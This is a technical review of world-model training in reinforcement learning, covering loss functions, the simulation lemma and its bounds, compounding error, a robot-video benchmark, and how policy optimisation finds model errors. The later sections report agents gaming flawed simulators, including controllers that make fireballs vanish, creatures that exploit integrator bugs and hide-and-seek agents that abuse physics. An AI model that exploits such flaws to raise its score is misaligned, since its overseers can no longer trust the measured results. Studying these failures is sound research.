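Some errors remain no matter how much data a model is trained on. Suppose a robot knocks a mug at the edge of an 80-centimetre table, and the mug stays up half the time and falls to the floor the other half. A model that predicts a single height and is trained on squared error minimizes its average loss by predicting 40 centimetres. That loss is 1,600, compared with 3,200 for predicting either real outcome. The trained model therefore predicts a mug hanging in the air, and training it on more recordings of the same event does not correct the error.

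Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses this gap between theory and practice to explain the poor reputation of learned models. The standard guarantee, the simulation lemma, limits the error in a policy's predicted return if the model's one-step predictions are accurate in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The model always places the mug at 40 centimetres, where the real mug never is, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The distance is also 1 if the world is perfectly predictable and the model always places the mug one millimetre off. A model can therefore have a small squared error and still not meet the lemma's condition.

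The theory usually assumes a different loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next state, and training minimises

−log P(s′ | s, a)

averaged over the recorded transitions. With enough data that cover the policy's behaviour, and a network able to represent the true probabilities, this does make the total variation distance small. But if the states are camera images, every possible image needs its own probability, which makes the loss hard to use. Jiang writes that very few deep-learning systems combine it with a model that predicts probabilities. Video generators that start from random noise, such as Hansen and Wang's, can at least show a standing mug in one rollout and a fallen one in another.

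Squared error can still work if small mistakes have small consequences. Write V(s) for the return that the learned model predicts from state s. Jiang's condition is that for some constant L and any two states,

|V(s) − V(s̃)| ≤ L ‖s − s̃‖

A small L is enough when the mug is in the middle of a table, because moving it a millimetre hardly changes what happens next. At the edge of a shelf, moving it a millimetre can make it fall, so L has to be so large that the condition guarantees little. The condition holds in standard linear control problems, where squared error is also equivalent to the probability-based loss if the noise is Gaussian and its size is known.

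### Losses on an internal code

Some world models predict a compact code instead of images. They learn an encoder φ that produces this code from an observation, and the loss compares the predicted next code with the encoder's output for the real next observation. Because the encoder also determines what the model has to predict, training can lower the loss by leaving hard-to-predict information out of the code.

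Suppose every bump turns the mug's handle left or right at random, and the robot can lift the mug only from the handle's side. If the model's code includes the handle's direction, each bump adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, because the new direction is unpredictable. If the code omits the direction, the model incurs that loss only when the robot tries a grip, because it can't predict whether the grip will succeed. When the recordings contain one grip for every ten bumps, omitting the direction produces a tenth of the loss, so training favors leaving it out. A policy that relies on the resulting code can't choose the correct side to grip.

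In Jiang's analysis, the loss is the sum of the model's avoidable error and the randomness that remains in the code's dynamics. Only the avoidable error should count, but the randomness changes with the encoder and nobody can measure it separately. If the code's true dynamics are deterministic, the problem disappears and the method probably works in theory.

### Losses on rewards

Another approach compares only rewards. The training program starts from a recorded state, runs the recorded actions through the model, and adds up the squared differences between predicted and recorded rewards. Researchers informally call this the MuZero loss, after the game-playing program. All models predict the same quantity, so the encoder no longer influences the target. Jiang analyses a simplified version and shows with a two-step example that a false model can still have a lower loss than the true one.

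Whatever the agent does first, it arrives in state A or state C with probability 1/2 each, then chooses left or right. Left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and right earns the reverse. A false model predicts that the agent always arrives in a third state, B, where either choice earns 1/2. The data come from an agent that chooses at random.

To be scored, the true model has to draw its own A or C, and it draws the wrong one half the time. Its predicted reward is then off by 1. The false model's prediction is off by 1/2 every time. Their average losses are

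true model: ½ × 0² + ½ × 1² = 1/2

false model: (½)² = 1/4

Training therefore selects the false model, which values a policy that goes left in A and right in C at 1/2, although that policy always earns 1. More data would not change the losses. Averaging many draws from the true model before comparing rewards would lower its loss to 1/4, which only ties with the false model's loss. The loss leaves out which state the agent reached, so it does not account for the agent's ability to observe that state before choosing an action.

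Jiang's other example is deterministic. In the real environment, the final reward is 1 if the last action is left and 0 if it is right, and earlier actions have no effect. A false model makes the same predictions, except that it predicts a reward of 100 if the agent goes right at every step. When actions are chosen at random over 20 steps, only about one recording in a million contains that sequence, so the reward loss will almost certainly fail to distinguish the false model from the true one. The false model therefore predicts a return of 100 for a policy that always goes right, when the true return is 0. A loss that compared predicted states would quickly detect the error, because the false model's states record every past action and the real states don't.

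These examples are constructed and don't prove that reward losses fail on ordinary tasks. Jiang cites later work suggesting that the loss may be justified in certain linear control problems with Gaussian noise. MuZero's best-known successes were in board games such as Go and chess, whose rules involve no chance.

### Better predictions and worse plans

Even a reasonable loss averages error over the recordings, while a planner or policy depends on predictions in the situations its choices lead to. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch" in the title of a 2020 paper. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) cites that paper for the point that a low error in the predicted state doesn't necessarily lead to good performance on the task.

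Hansen and Wang's experiment on the ten new tasks gives a more recent example. The second column below shows, in decibels, how much better the predicted video was than repeating the last real frame. Each gain of 10 decibels means the squared pixel error is ten times smaller.

| Recordings used for retraining | Gain over a still image | Action-shuffle ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 dB | 1.29 | 0.276 |
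| No actions (all commands zero) | +0.66 dB | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 dB | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the round-trip residual | +3.00 dB | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | +2.84 dB | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 dB | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 dB | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Before retraining, the model's videos of the new tasks were much worse than a still image, yet planning with it scored more than twice the 0.118 achieved by acting at random. Retraining on recordings without actions improved every measure of prediction but lowered the planning score to 0.163. Such recordings show what the scenes look like but contain almost nothing about how to earn a reward. Among the retrained models, though, better video mostly went with better planning. Small differences between rows mean little because the scores come from only three episodes per task. A planning score also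 depends on the reward predictor and the search program.

### Testing the response to actions

A planner compares what would happen under different actions, so Gaggar and colleagues measure that comparison directly. Let f(s, u) be the state that follows action u. They change the action slightly, by δ, and record the true change in the outcome:

Δ = f(s, u + δ) − f(s, u)

If Δ is the true change and Δ̂ is the change the world model predicts, the error is ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖. For example, if a slightly harder push moves a cube 10 millimetres further and the model predicts 6, the error is 0.4. A model that ignores the action predicts no change, so its error is 1. A model whose only mistake is always placing the cube 5 millimetres too far left has an error of 0, because the constant offset cancels out when one predicted position is subtracted from the other.

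They applied the test to TD-MPC2, an existing world model, on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They retrained only its dynamics network, using 100,000 recorded interactions each time. Training on successful demonstrations and training on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions led to similar errors in the predicted state. But the model trained with noise predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% more accurately for the cube and about 48% more accurately for the peg. Training on recordings spread evenly over the workspace gave the worst results on both measures, probably because spreading a fixed amount of data so widely left it too sparse everywhere, including near the task.

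The test requires restarting from exactly the same state with a different action, so it currently works only in simulation. Gaggar and colleagues also do not establish how much planning improves when a model responds better to actions.

### Bias towards success

Demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, so the object almost always rises after the gripper closes on it. A network can achieve a low loss by learning that sequence without learning how the grip works. It may then predict a successful lift even when the gripper misses the object. A policy trained or tested in this model would get credit for failed grasps.

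*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares videos generated by seven world models with real recordings. Each model receives only the first image of a recording and the complete sequence of actions, and generates the rest of the video. The 335 recordings come from two kinds of robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, and from human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, and about 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings fail. In 60 recordings, a policy controls the AgiBot, and the robot's movements include hesitations and corrections that human operators seldom make.

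People marked the end of each attempt. GPT-5.5, a language model, then described the real outcome in short statements, such as "the banana is on the table", and checked the same statements against the generated image. A second measure compares the generated positions of the arm and objects with the real ones, and a third compares the appearance of the regions where they interact. The overall score is the average of the three, from 0 to 100.

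In one fruit-picking example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. Before the tests, Duan and colleagues had adapted the AgiBot models to recordings in which around 20% of the attempts were failed or poor, so that the models could learn the results of mistakes. The published scores average successes and failures together, so readers can't tell from them how often a model showed a success where the real robot failed. The opposite error also occurs. In a drawer example, the real robot closes every drawer, but the generated video leaves one open, although it follows the arm well.

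The table gives the results for human-operated AgiBot recordings, first for the opening 30 seconds and then for the whole recording.

| World model | Overall, 30 seconds | Overall, full length | Outcome, full length | Position, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 | 73.49 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 | 25.26 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 | 18.10 |
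| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 | 29.44 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 | 37.60 |

Every model got worse as the video went on, though at different rates. Cosmos 3 ranked second over 30 seconds but last over the full length, while IRASim rose from last to second. A ranking from short clips would therefore mislead someone choosing a model for long tasks. The outcome scores are probably also inflated, because the statements for fruit and towels cover every object whose state is clear, including those the robot never touched, so a model gets credit for leaving them where they were.

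The models predicted the arm's motion much more accurately than its effect on objects. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the objects', and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap in every group of recordings. The arm's path follows almost directly from the commands, whereas an object's path depends on contact, where a few millimetres can change the result. When the policy controlled the robot, IRASim's outcome score was 62.2 and GE-Sim 2.0's was 57.0. That difference is within the margin of error, although GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher on position, 78.7 to 51.6.

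GE-Sim 2.0 draws the commanded gripper positions into each camera view before predicting the next images. Duan and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its accuracy, but the models also differ in memory, design and earlier training. GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the test robot. On the YAM robot, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from about 20 points to about 7.

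Duan and colleagues work for AgiBot, NVIDIA and three universities, and some of them also have a stake in the ranking. NVIDIA makes Cosmos 3, and the names of several of Duan's co-authors also appear on the DreamDojo and GE-Sim 2.0 papers. Cosmos 3's last place over full recordings is evidence against simple favouritism. Separately, 119 people compared pairs of generated videos with the real one, and their choices agreed with the benchmark's measures 88% to 93% of the time. This supports the scoring, but GE-Sim 2.0 still had the advantage of being tested on a robot very similar to the one it first learned from. Duan and colleagues have released the recordings and code, so outside groups can repeat the comparison.

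## How one-step errors become errors in predicted return

The loss that trains a world model measures errors in individual predictions, but anyone training a policy in the model needs to know how far the model's predicted return can differ from the real return. The simulation lemma bounds this difference for both hand-built simulators and learned models. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published it in 2002 in work on efficient exploration.

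### Deriving the simulation lemma

Fix one policy π, and suppose for now that the model's rewards are correct and only its transition probabilities P̂ differ from the real ones, P. Imagine a rollout that begins in the real world and switches to the model partway through. Let J_k be the policy's expected return when the real world supplies the first k next states and the model supplies the rest. Then J₀ is the return in the model, and J_k approaches the real return as k grows. The whole gap is a sum of small ones:

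J_real − J_model = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + (J₃ − J₂) + …

The two returns in each bracket differ by a single transition. Take J_{k+1} and J_k. In both, the real world supplies the first k next states, so the policy reaches the same states with the same probabilities, and the rewards up to that point cancel. The next state s′ then comes from P in one case and from P̂ in the other. After that the model supplies everything in both cases, so the rest of the return is V̂(s′), the return that the model predicts from s′. The difference is

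J_{k+1} − J_k = γ^{k+1} × average of Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states, and the average is over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the real world at step k.

Suppose the real arm drops the mug at some step with probability 2%, and the simulated arm with probability 1%. The model predicts a further return of 8 if the mug is still in the gripper and 0 if it has fallen. Replacing the simulated probabilities with the real ones at this step changes the predicted return by (0.98 − 0.99) × 8 + (0.02 − 0.01) × 0, or −0.08 before discounting.

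For a general limit, replace V̂ with the largest possible return, V_max, and ignore the signs. The sum is then at most V_max times the L1 error ‖P − P̂‖₁, which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. (It is twice the total variation distance, and equals 0.02 in the mug example.) The discounts γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1−γ), which is less than 1/(1−γ). This gives the bound in the form that Jiang uses:

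|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ V_max/(1−γ) × average L1 error

The average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in the real world, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V_max is 1/(1−γ). An average L1 error of 0.01 means that the model misplaces an average of half a percent of the probability at each step. With that error and γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, which gives the robot arm an effective horizon of only five seconds, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, out of a possible 100. Any two returns between 0 and 100 differ by at most 100, so this bound gives no information.

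### Linear or quadratic growth

Jiang calls this growth linear in the horizon and "the best one can hope for in general". Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it quadratic. Both describe the same dependence, but Jiang keeps V_max as a single symbol, leaving one visible factor of 1/(1−γ). Luo and colleagues write V_max as R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest reward for one step, which gives R_max/(1−γ)². If the effective horizon grows tenfold, the bound grows a hundredfold. The largest possible return also grows tenfold, so the bound grows tenfold relative to that return.

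In some tasks V_max doesn't grow with the horizon. The mug task gives a single reward of 1, so its return can't exceed 1 however long the attempt lasts. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for processes of this kind, in which H stages lead to one reward between 0 and 1. If the total variation distance is at most ε at every stage and the reward rule is exact, the predicted value is off by at most Hε or 1, whichever is smaller. With ε = 0.005, the error after 100 stages is at most 0.5.

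### The tightest possible bound

The original lemma also allows for wrong rewards. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, present it, the error in a policy's value is at most

ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest reward error and ε_T is the largest L1 error in any state. The second term is a little under half of Jiang's, because he leaves out a factor of γ/2 for simplicity.

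Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overestimates how errors build up. It adds a fresh ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, even when the model has already misplaced most of it. With ε_T = 0.01, the total reaches 100% after 200 steps and continues to grow. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability on which the model and the real world still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so after 200 steps at least 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, remains. Adding up the discounted rewards on this basis gives

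error in value ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the three bounds for exact rewards and an L1 error of 0.01 in every state.

| γ | Largest possible return | Jiang's form | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The new bound never exceeds the largest possible return. The original bound is its linear approximation, so the two are nearly equal when errors are small and horizons are short.

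A loss of 33 out of 100 is still large, but the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr's example reaches it exactly. In the mug version of their example, a robot earns 1 at every step while it holds the mug. The real robot never drops the mug, but in the model the mug has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step, and the robot can't pick it up again. With γ = 0.99, the real return is 100 and the model predicts 66.9.

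The result also limits regret, which is how far the policy that is best in the model falls short of the best real policy. Regret is at most twice the bound on the error in predicted return, because the model can overestimate the return of the first policy and underestimate that of the second. At γ = 0.9 and an L1 error of 0.01, regret is at most 0.86 out of a maximum return of 10.

### A bound for smooth, deterministic worlds

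Bounds based on probabilities are useless for the model that always places the mug one millimetre off, even though its error may hardly matter. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a bound based on distances between states instead. It applies to deterministic worlds, where taking action a in state s leads to the state f(s, a), and the model predicts f̂(s, a). ε_dyn is the largest distance between f(s, a) and f̂(s, a) over all states and actions, and ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward.

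The bound also depends on how smooth the task and the policy are. If two states are a distance d apart, the policy's actions in them differ by at most L_π d. If two state-action pairs are a distance d apart, the next states differ by at most L_f d and the rewards by at most L_r d.

Start the real world and the model in the same state. After one step they are at most ε_dyn apart. At the next step the policy receives two slightly different states and chooses two slightly different actions, so the dynamics can multiply the gap by up to K = L_f(1 + L_π). The model then adds another error of up to ε_dyn. After t steps the gap is at most

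ε_dyn (1 + K + K² + … + K^{t−1})

This levels off if K is below 1, grows steadily if K equals 1, and grows exponentially if K is above 1. Timor and colleagues convert the gap into a difference in rewards, add the discounted differences, and obtain

|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)/[(1−γ)(1 − γK)] × ε_dyn

The formula holds only if γK < 1, so that discounting outpaces the growth of the gap. They leave the other case open.

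Suppose γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.8 and L_π = 0.25, so K = 1, and the reward changes by at most 0.01 per millimetre. If the model is off by up to a millimetre at each step, the predicted return is off by at most about 1.1 out of 10. A reward error of up to 0.01 at each step adds at most 0.1.

The condition γK < 1 is hard to meet in robotics. An object that nobody touches stays where it is, so an error in a mug's position persists and L_f is at least 1. At γ = 0.99, L_π must then be below about 0.01, so the policy's actions can hardly vary with the state. The condition is this strict partly because the proof assumes that every response by the policy widens the gap between the predicted and real states as much as the constants allow. In practice, a policy that steers the gripper towards the mug often shrinks that gap.

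Timor and colleagues compared the bound with the actual gap in 525 simulated configurations, 375 of them linear control problems. The bound, which is proved, held in every one. The gap came within 0.1% of the bound in a few cases, but at the median the bound was about 65 times too large, so it is a poor forecast of the error in any particular model. It does show that smoother dynamics, rewards and policies make a model safer to train in, because they all reduce the effect of ε_dyn. Smoothing helps only if any increase in ε_dyn doesn't outweigh that reduction.

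Separating the two errors also helps engineers decide which data to collect. In a synthetic task, Timor and colleagues found that using ten times as much data cut the squared reward error by about 89%, but the squared dynamics error by only about 22%. They note that a reward is a single number, whereas a state consists of many, and that the rates depend on the task and the networks.

### When the policy leaves the data

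The average in the simulation lemma covers states that the new policy visits. Engineers measure a model's error on recordings, which some other policy or a human operator produced. To convert one average into the other, theorists use the coverage ratio C, the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state and action more often than the recordings do:

average error on the policy's states ≤ C × average error on the recorded states

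Suppose 1% of the recordings show fast swings of the arm, and the model has an L1 error of 1 on those and no error elsewhere. Its average error on the recordings is 0.01. For a policy that spends half its time on fast swings, C is 50 and the model's average error is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, Jiang's form of the bound rises from 1 to 50, which exceeds the largest possible return of 10. If the recordings contain no fast swings, C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee, however low the loss was.

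Luo and colleagues describe another version, which measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those in the data. Both distances in it are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If ε_m is the model's average divergence on the recorded data and ε_π is the policy's largest divergence from the data-collecting policy in any state, the error in predicted return is at most

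√2 γR_max/(1−γ)² × √ε_m + 2√2 R_max/(1−γ)² × √ε_π

Better predictions on the recorded data shrink only the ε_m term. The ε_π term stays the same even when ε_m is zero, because accuracy on the recordings is no guarantee of accuracy elsewhere. It also grows quickly. If the recordings come from a policy that goes left half the time and the new policy goes left 57% of the time, ε_π is about 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, this term alone is about 28 out of a possible 10. Training a policy means changing its choices, so this bound soon says nothing about the policy that training produces. (Luo and colleagues give the horizon factor as the reason why some methods use only short rollouts.)

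Jiang points out that the simulation lemma also holds with the model and the real world swapped in the derivation. The lemma then averages the one-step errors over the states that the policy visits in the model, and the corresponding coverage ratio compares those states with the recordings. This ratio is easier to examine than one that depends on unknown real behaviour, because engineers can generate as many model rollouts as they like. It would also expose the false model in Jiang's example, which predicts a reward of 100 for going right twenty times in a row. The policy that does this visits model states that the real environment never enters, so the recordings contain no examples of them.

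### The argument over compounding error

Compounding error is the usual explanation for the failures of learned models. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) write that inaccuracies in learned models tend to make long rollouts unreliable. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to using a one-step model's output as its next input. A model that predicts several steps at once avoids reusing its output within those steps, but it must learn a more complicated relationship and can make larger errors.

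Jiang disputes the belief, held by many researchers, that model-based methods suffer more from compounding errors than model-free ones. The simulation lemma limits compounding to a single factor of 1/(1−γ) beyond V_max, and almost every method that learns from single transitions, including many model-free ones, has at least that factor. For finding a good policy rather than evaluating a given one, the guarantees for popular model-free methods often contain 1/(1−γ)², while the model-based guarantee keeps the single factor.

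Jiang therefore attributes the problem to the one-step error. A model trained on squared error, such as the one that predicts a mug hanging in the air, can have the largest possible L1 error after a single step, before any errors accumulate. He offers this as one possible explanation, and his note contains no experiments. His main evidence is an earlier finding that learned models readily generate states the real system can never produce.

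### Impossible states

That finding comes from *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016), which used a small video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, each hit adds 10, and a hit in the column of the target's bullseye adds another 10. The bullseyes move from side to side, and when one is in the centre, a single image doesn't show which way it will go next. The model receives only the current image and uses the surrounding pixels to predict each pixel separately, so it can't predict the bullseyes, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

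Suppose a bullseye in the centre will move to the left or right pixel, and the model lights each of them with probability 1/2. Because the model draws the pixels independently, it shows two bullseyes a quarter of the time and none another quarter of the time, though the real game never shows either. It gives the correct image a probability of only 1/4, so its L1 error is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2.

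In Talvitie's example, the model had the lowest one-step error its design allowed, but its first predicted image still contained errors. No training image resembled that image, so the next prediction contained more. Within a few steps the targets had usually vanished, and the model was useless for deciding when to shoot. Another model of the same design made the same errors on real images, so one-step error on real states can't distinguish the two. But the second model predicted sensibly from its own faulty images, so its targets stayed in place and an agent could plan with it.

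Talvitie's remedy trains a model on its own mistakes. The game and the model run side by side with the same actions, and the model is trained to predict the game's next image from its own current image, which may be one the game could never produce. For deterministic worlds and actions chosen without regard to the state, Talvitie proved that the error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted value than ordinary one-step error does. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, the method learned a good policy while ordinary training failed. Ordinary training did better when the bullseyes were fixed, a version of the game that the model could represent perfectly.

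The method handles randomness poorly. If a coin lands heads in the real environment but tails in a perfect model, training treats the model's tails as a mistake and teaches the model to predict that tails turns into heads. Long training rollouts can also make a model worse, even in a deterministic game. When Talvitie used a single model for every step, training it to correct badly garbled images taught it that targets can appear from nowhere, which garbled later images further. Using a separate model for each step, or shortening the training rollouts, prevented this.

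Impossible states also have no correct reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a bullet that hits a bullseye and leaves a garbled explosion in the model's next image. A reward function that is right about every real image could still assign any number to this one. The sensible value is 20, the reward the real game would have given at that step. Talvitie therefore trains the reward predictor on the model's images, paired with the rewards that the real game gives for the same actions. A wrong state does not by itself increase the resulting error bound if its predicted reward matches the real one. Talvitie reports that this training can greatly improve planning with a flawed model, while even a reward function that is perfect on real states can lead to severe failures.

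### What remains of the common claim

Talvitie's results only partly support Jiang's argument. Shooter's model has a large one-step error, as Jiang's explanation requires. But the self-correcting model has the same one-step errors on real images and is still useful, so the size of the one-step error can't be the whole explanation. The models differ in what they predict from their own incorrect outputs, which is what people usually mean by compounding. The simulation lemma is consistent with this, because its bound is too loose to separate the two models when the one-step error is this large.

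Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of measure. In the smooth setting of Timor and colleagues, a model that is one millimetre off at each step, with K = 1.1, can be more than a metre off after 50 steps. That error compounds exponentially when measured in millimetres, but in total variation it is already at its maximum at the first step. This also makes it hard to tell how much the first predictions contributed to long-rollout failures, such as the falling WorldOracle scores.

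The lemma gives no reason to think that errors accumulate faster in model-based methods in general. These methods differ from model-free ones in that a model can receive an input that the world would never produce. A model-free method that learns from real experience can misjudge the value of a state, but it trains only on states that have occurred.

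## How policy optimisation finds a model's errors

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a model's estimate of any one policy's value. Training compares many policies and keeps the one that scores best in the model. A high score can come from good behaviour or from a model error in the policy's favour, so training tends to select a policy whose value the model overestimates. This happens even if the model's errors average zero.

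### The selection effect

Suppose engineers have several policies for the mug task, each of which succeeds 60% of the time in reality. The simulator's score for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points. If the engineers pick a policy before seeing the scores, its score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the policy with the best score is always the one with the most positive error.

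| Candidates | Average error of the best score | Its predicted success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 68% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 73% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 76% | 60% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, and is a little less than σ√(2 ln n) for n candidates whose errors have standard deviation σ, but a learning algorithm can search an enormous number of candidates without listing them. For example, a rollout might have 100 steps with two equally good actions at each step, and the model's estimate of what each action adds to the return might have an independent error of about 0.1. A policy fixed in advance collects 100 errors that mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.1 × √100 = 1. If the policy instead always takes the action the model rates higher, it collects the larger of two errors at each step,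 which averages 0.056 and adds up to 5.6 over 100 steps. With ten equally good actions at each step, the total is 15.4.

Real policies differ in quality, so selection also does some good. Suppose the true success rates of 100 policies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the model's errors. On average, the policy with the highest predicted success rate then has a predicted rate of 78% and a real rate of 69%, while the best of the hundred has a real rate of 73%. Selecting by predicted rate gains 9 points over selecting at random, although the prediction is 9 points too high. But if the true rates vary by only 1 point, the selected policy has a predicted rate of 73% and a real rate of 60.5%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage is error. Late in training, when the remaining candidates are about equally good, the model's errors largely determine which one is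 selected.

These figures assume independent errors of similar size. In practice, similar policies share many errors, and an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which policy is chosen. But a model can also be right almost everywhere and very wrong in one rare situation, like Jiang's false model that predicts a reward of 100 for going right at every step. A search that reaches such an error will keep the policy that exploits it.

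### Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment

The best-known demonstration is Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on Take Cover, a task from a version of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves sideways to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each image into a code of 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. It predicted the code as a mixture of several bell curves, so that one curve could represent a monster firing and another the monster not firing. A program then drew the next code from this mixture. They then evolved a controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside the model.

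In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing and made any fireball that started to form vanish. These movements don't have those effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy of this kind usually reaches states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, whereas someone playing the real game sees only the screen. This access made it easier for evolution to find movements that manipulated the memory.

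As a remedy, they varied the "temperature", which controls how random each draw is. The table gives average scores, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

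At a temperature of 0.10, the program almost never draws from the curve in which a monster fires. No fireballs appear whatever the agent does, so nearly every controller gets a perfect score and evolution has no basis for choosing between them. In the real game, the resulting controller did no better than moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber call it worse, but if both averages come from 100 games, a difference of 17 steps could be chance. This failure differs somewhat from the vanishing fireballs, where a bad controller scored higher in the model than a good one.

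At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model. The added randomness makes fireballs harder to predict and sometimes kills the agent for no visible reason, so a trick that needs an exact sequence of predictions seldom works. At 1.30, the model was too hard to learn from, and the real score fell. The spreads for the real game measure variation between games, not between training runs, so we can't tell from the table how reliably 1.15 would give the best real score again. Finding that setting also took tests in the real game, which training in a model is supposed to avoid.

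### Abused physics bugs

Optimisation also finds errors in hand-built simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects accounts from researchers who use artificial evolution. In one, Karl Sims was trying to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which adds energy to fast vibrations. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. After Sims fixed the simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

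In another experiment, the simulator used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, which made the time step so large that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, and the repeated pushes let the creatures move across the ground by vibrating.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, retells how Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. The first playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the field. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves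 along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the boundary by shoving them into a corner at an angle, so that the seekers couldn't use them.

Nobody meant to transfer these agents to robots, so the trick caused no real-world failures. The researchers objected to it because they wanted strategies that a person might try. They could spot it at once by watching the agents, but a robot policy that depends on simulated friction being 41% too high is much harder to catch, because its grip looks normal in the simulator.

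In a more recent example, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trained networks to model mazes from 500 recorded moves. The networks predicted about 88% of moves correctly in mazes of 10 by 10 cells. The wrong predictions don't cancel out, because a planner loses only a few steps going round a wall that exists only in the model, but its shortest predicted route may lead straight through a wall the model has missed. One illustration in the paper shows a predicted route that passes through such a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven.

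Their repair is to ask people which of two predicted rollouts looks more physically realistic. Asking which one does the task better would favour the route through the wall. Most of the comparisons start from places where the predictions of several copies of the model differ. With 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 97%, against 93% when the starting places were chosen evenly. But a program with access to the true maze gave the answers in place of people, and the researchers measured the model's predictions, not the behaviour of policies trained in it.

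### When a model reverses the order of two policies

An earlier paper from the same group at Edinburgh and Stanford, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), gives model exploitation a formal definition based on ranking. For a given task and set of policies, the real world and a model are exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

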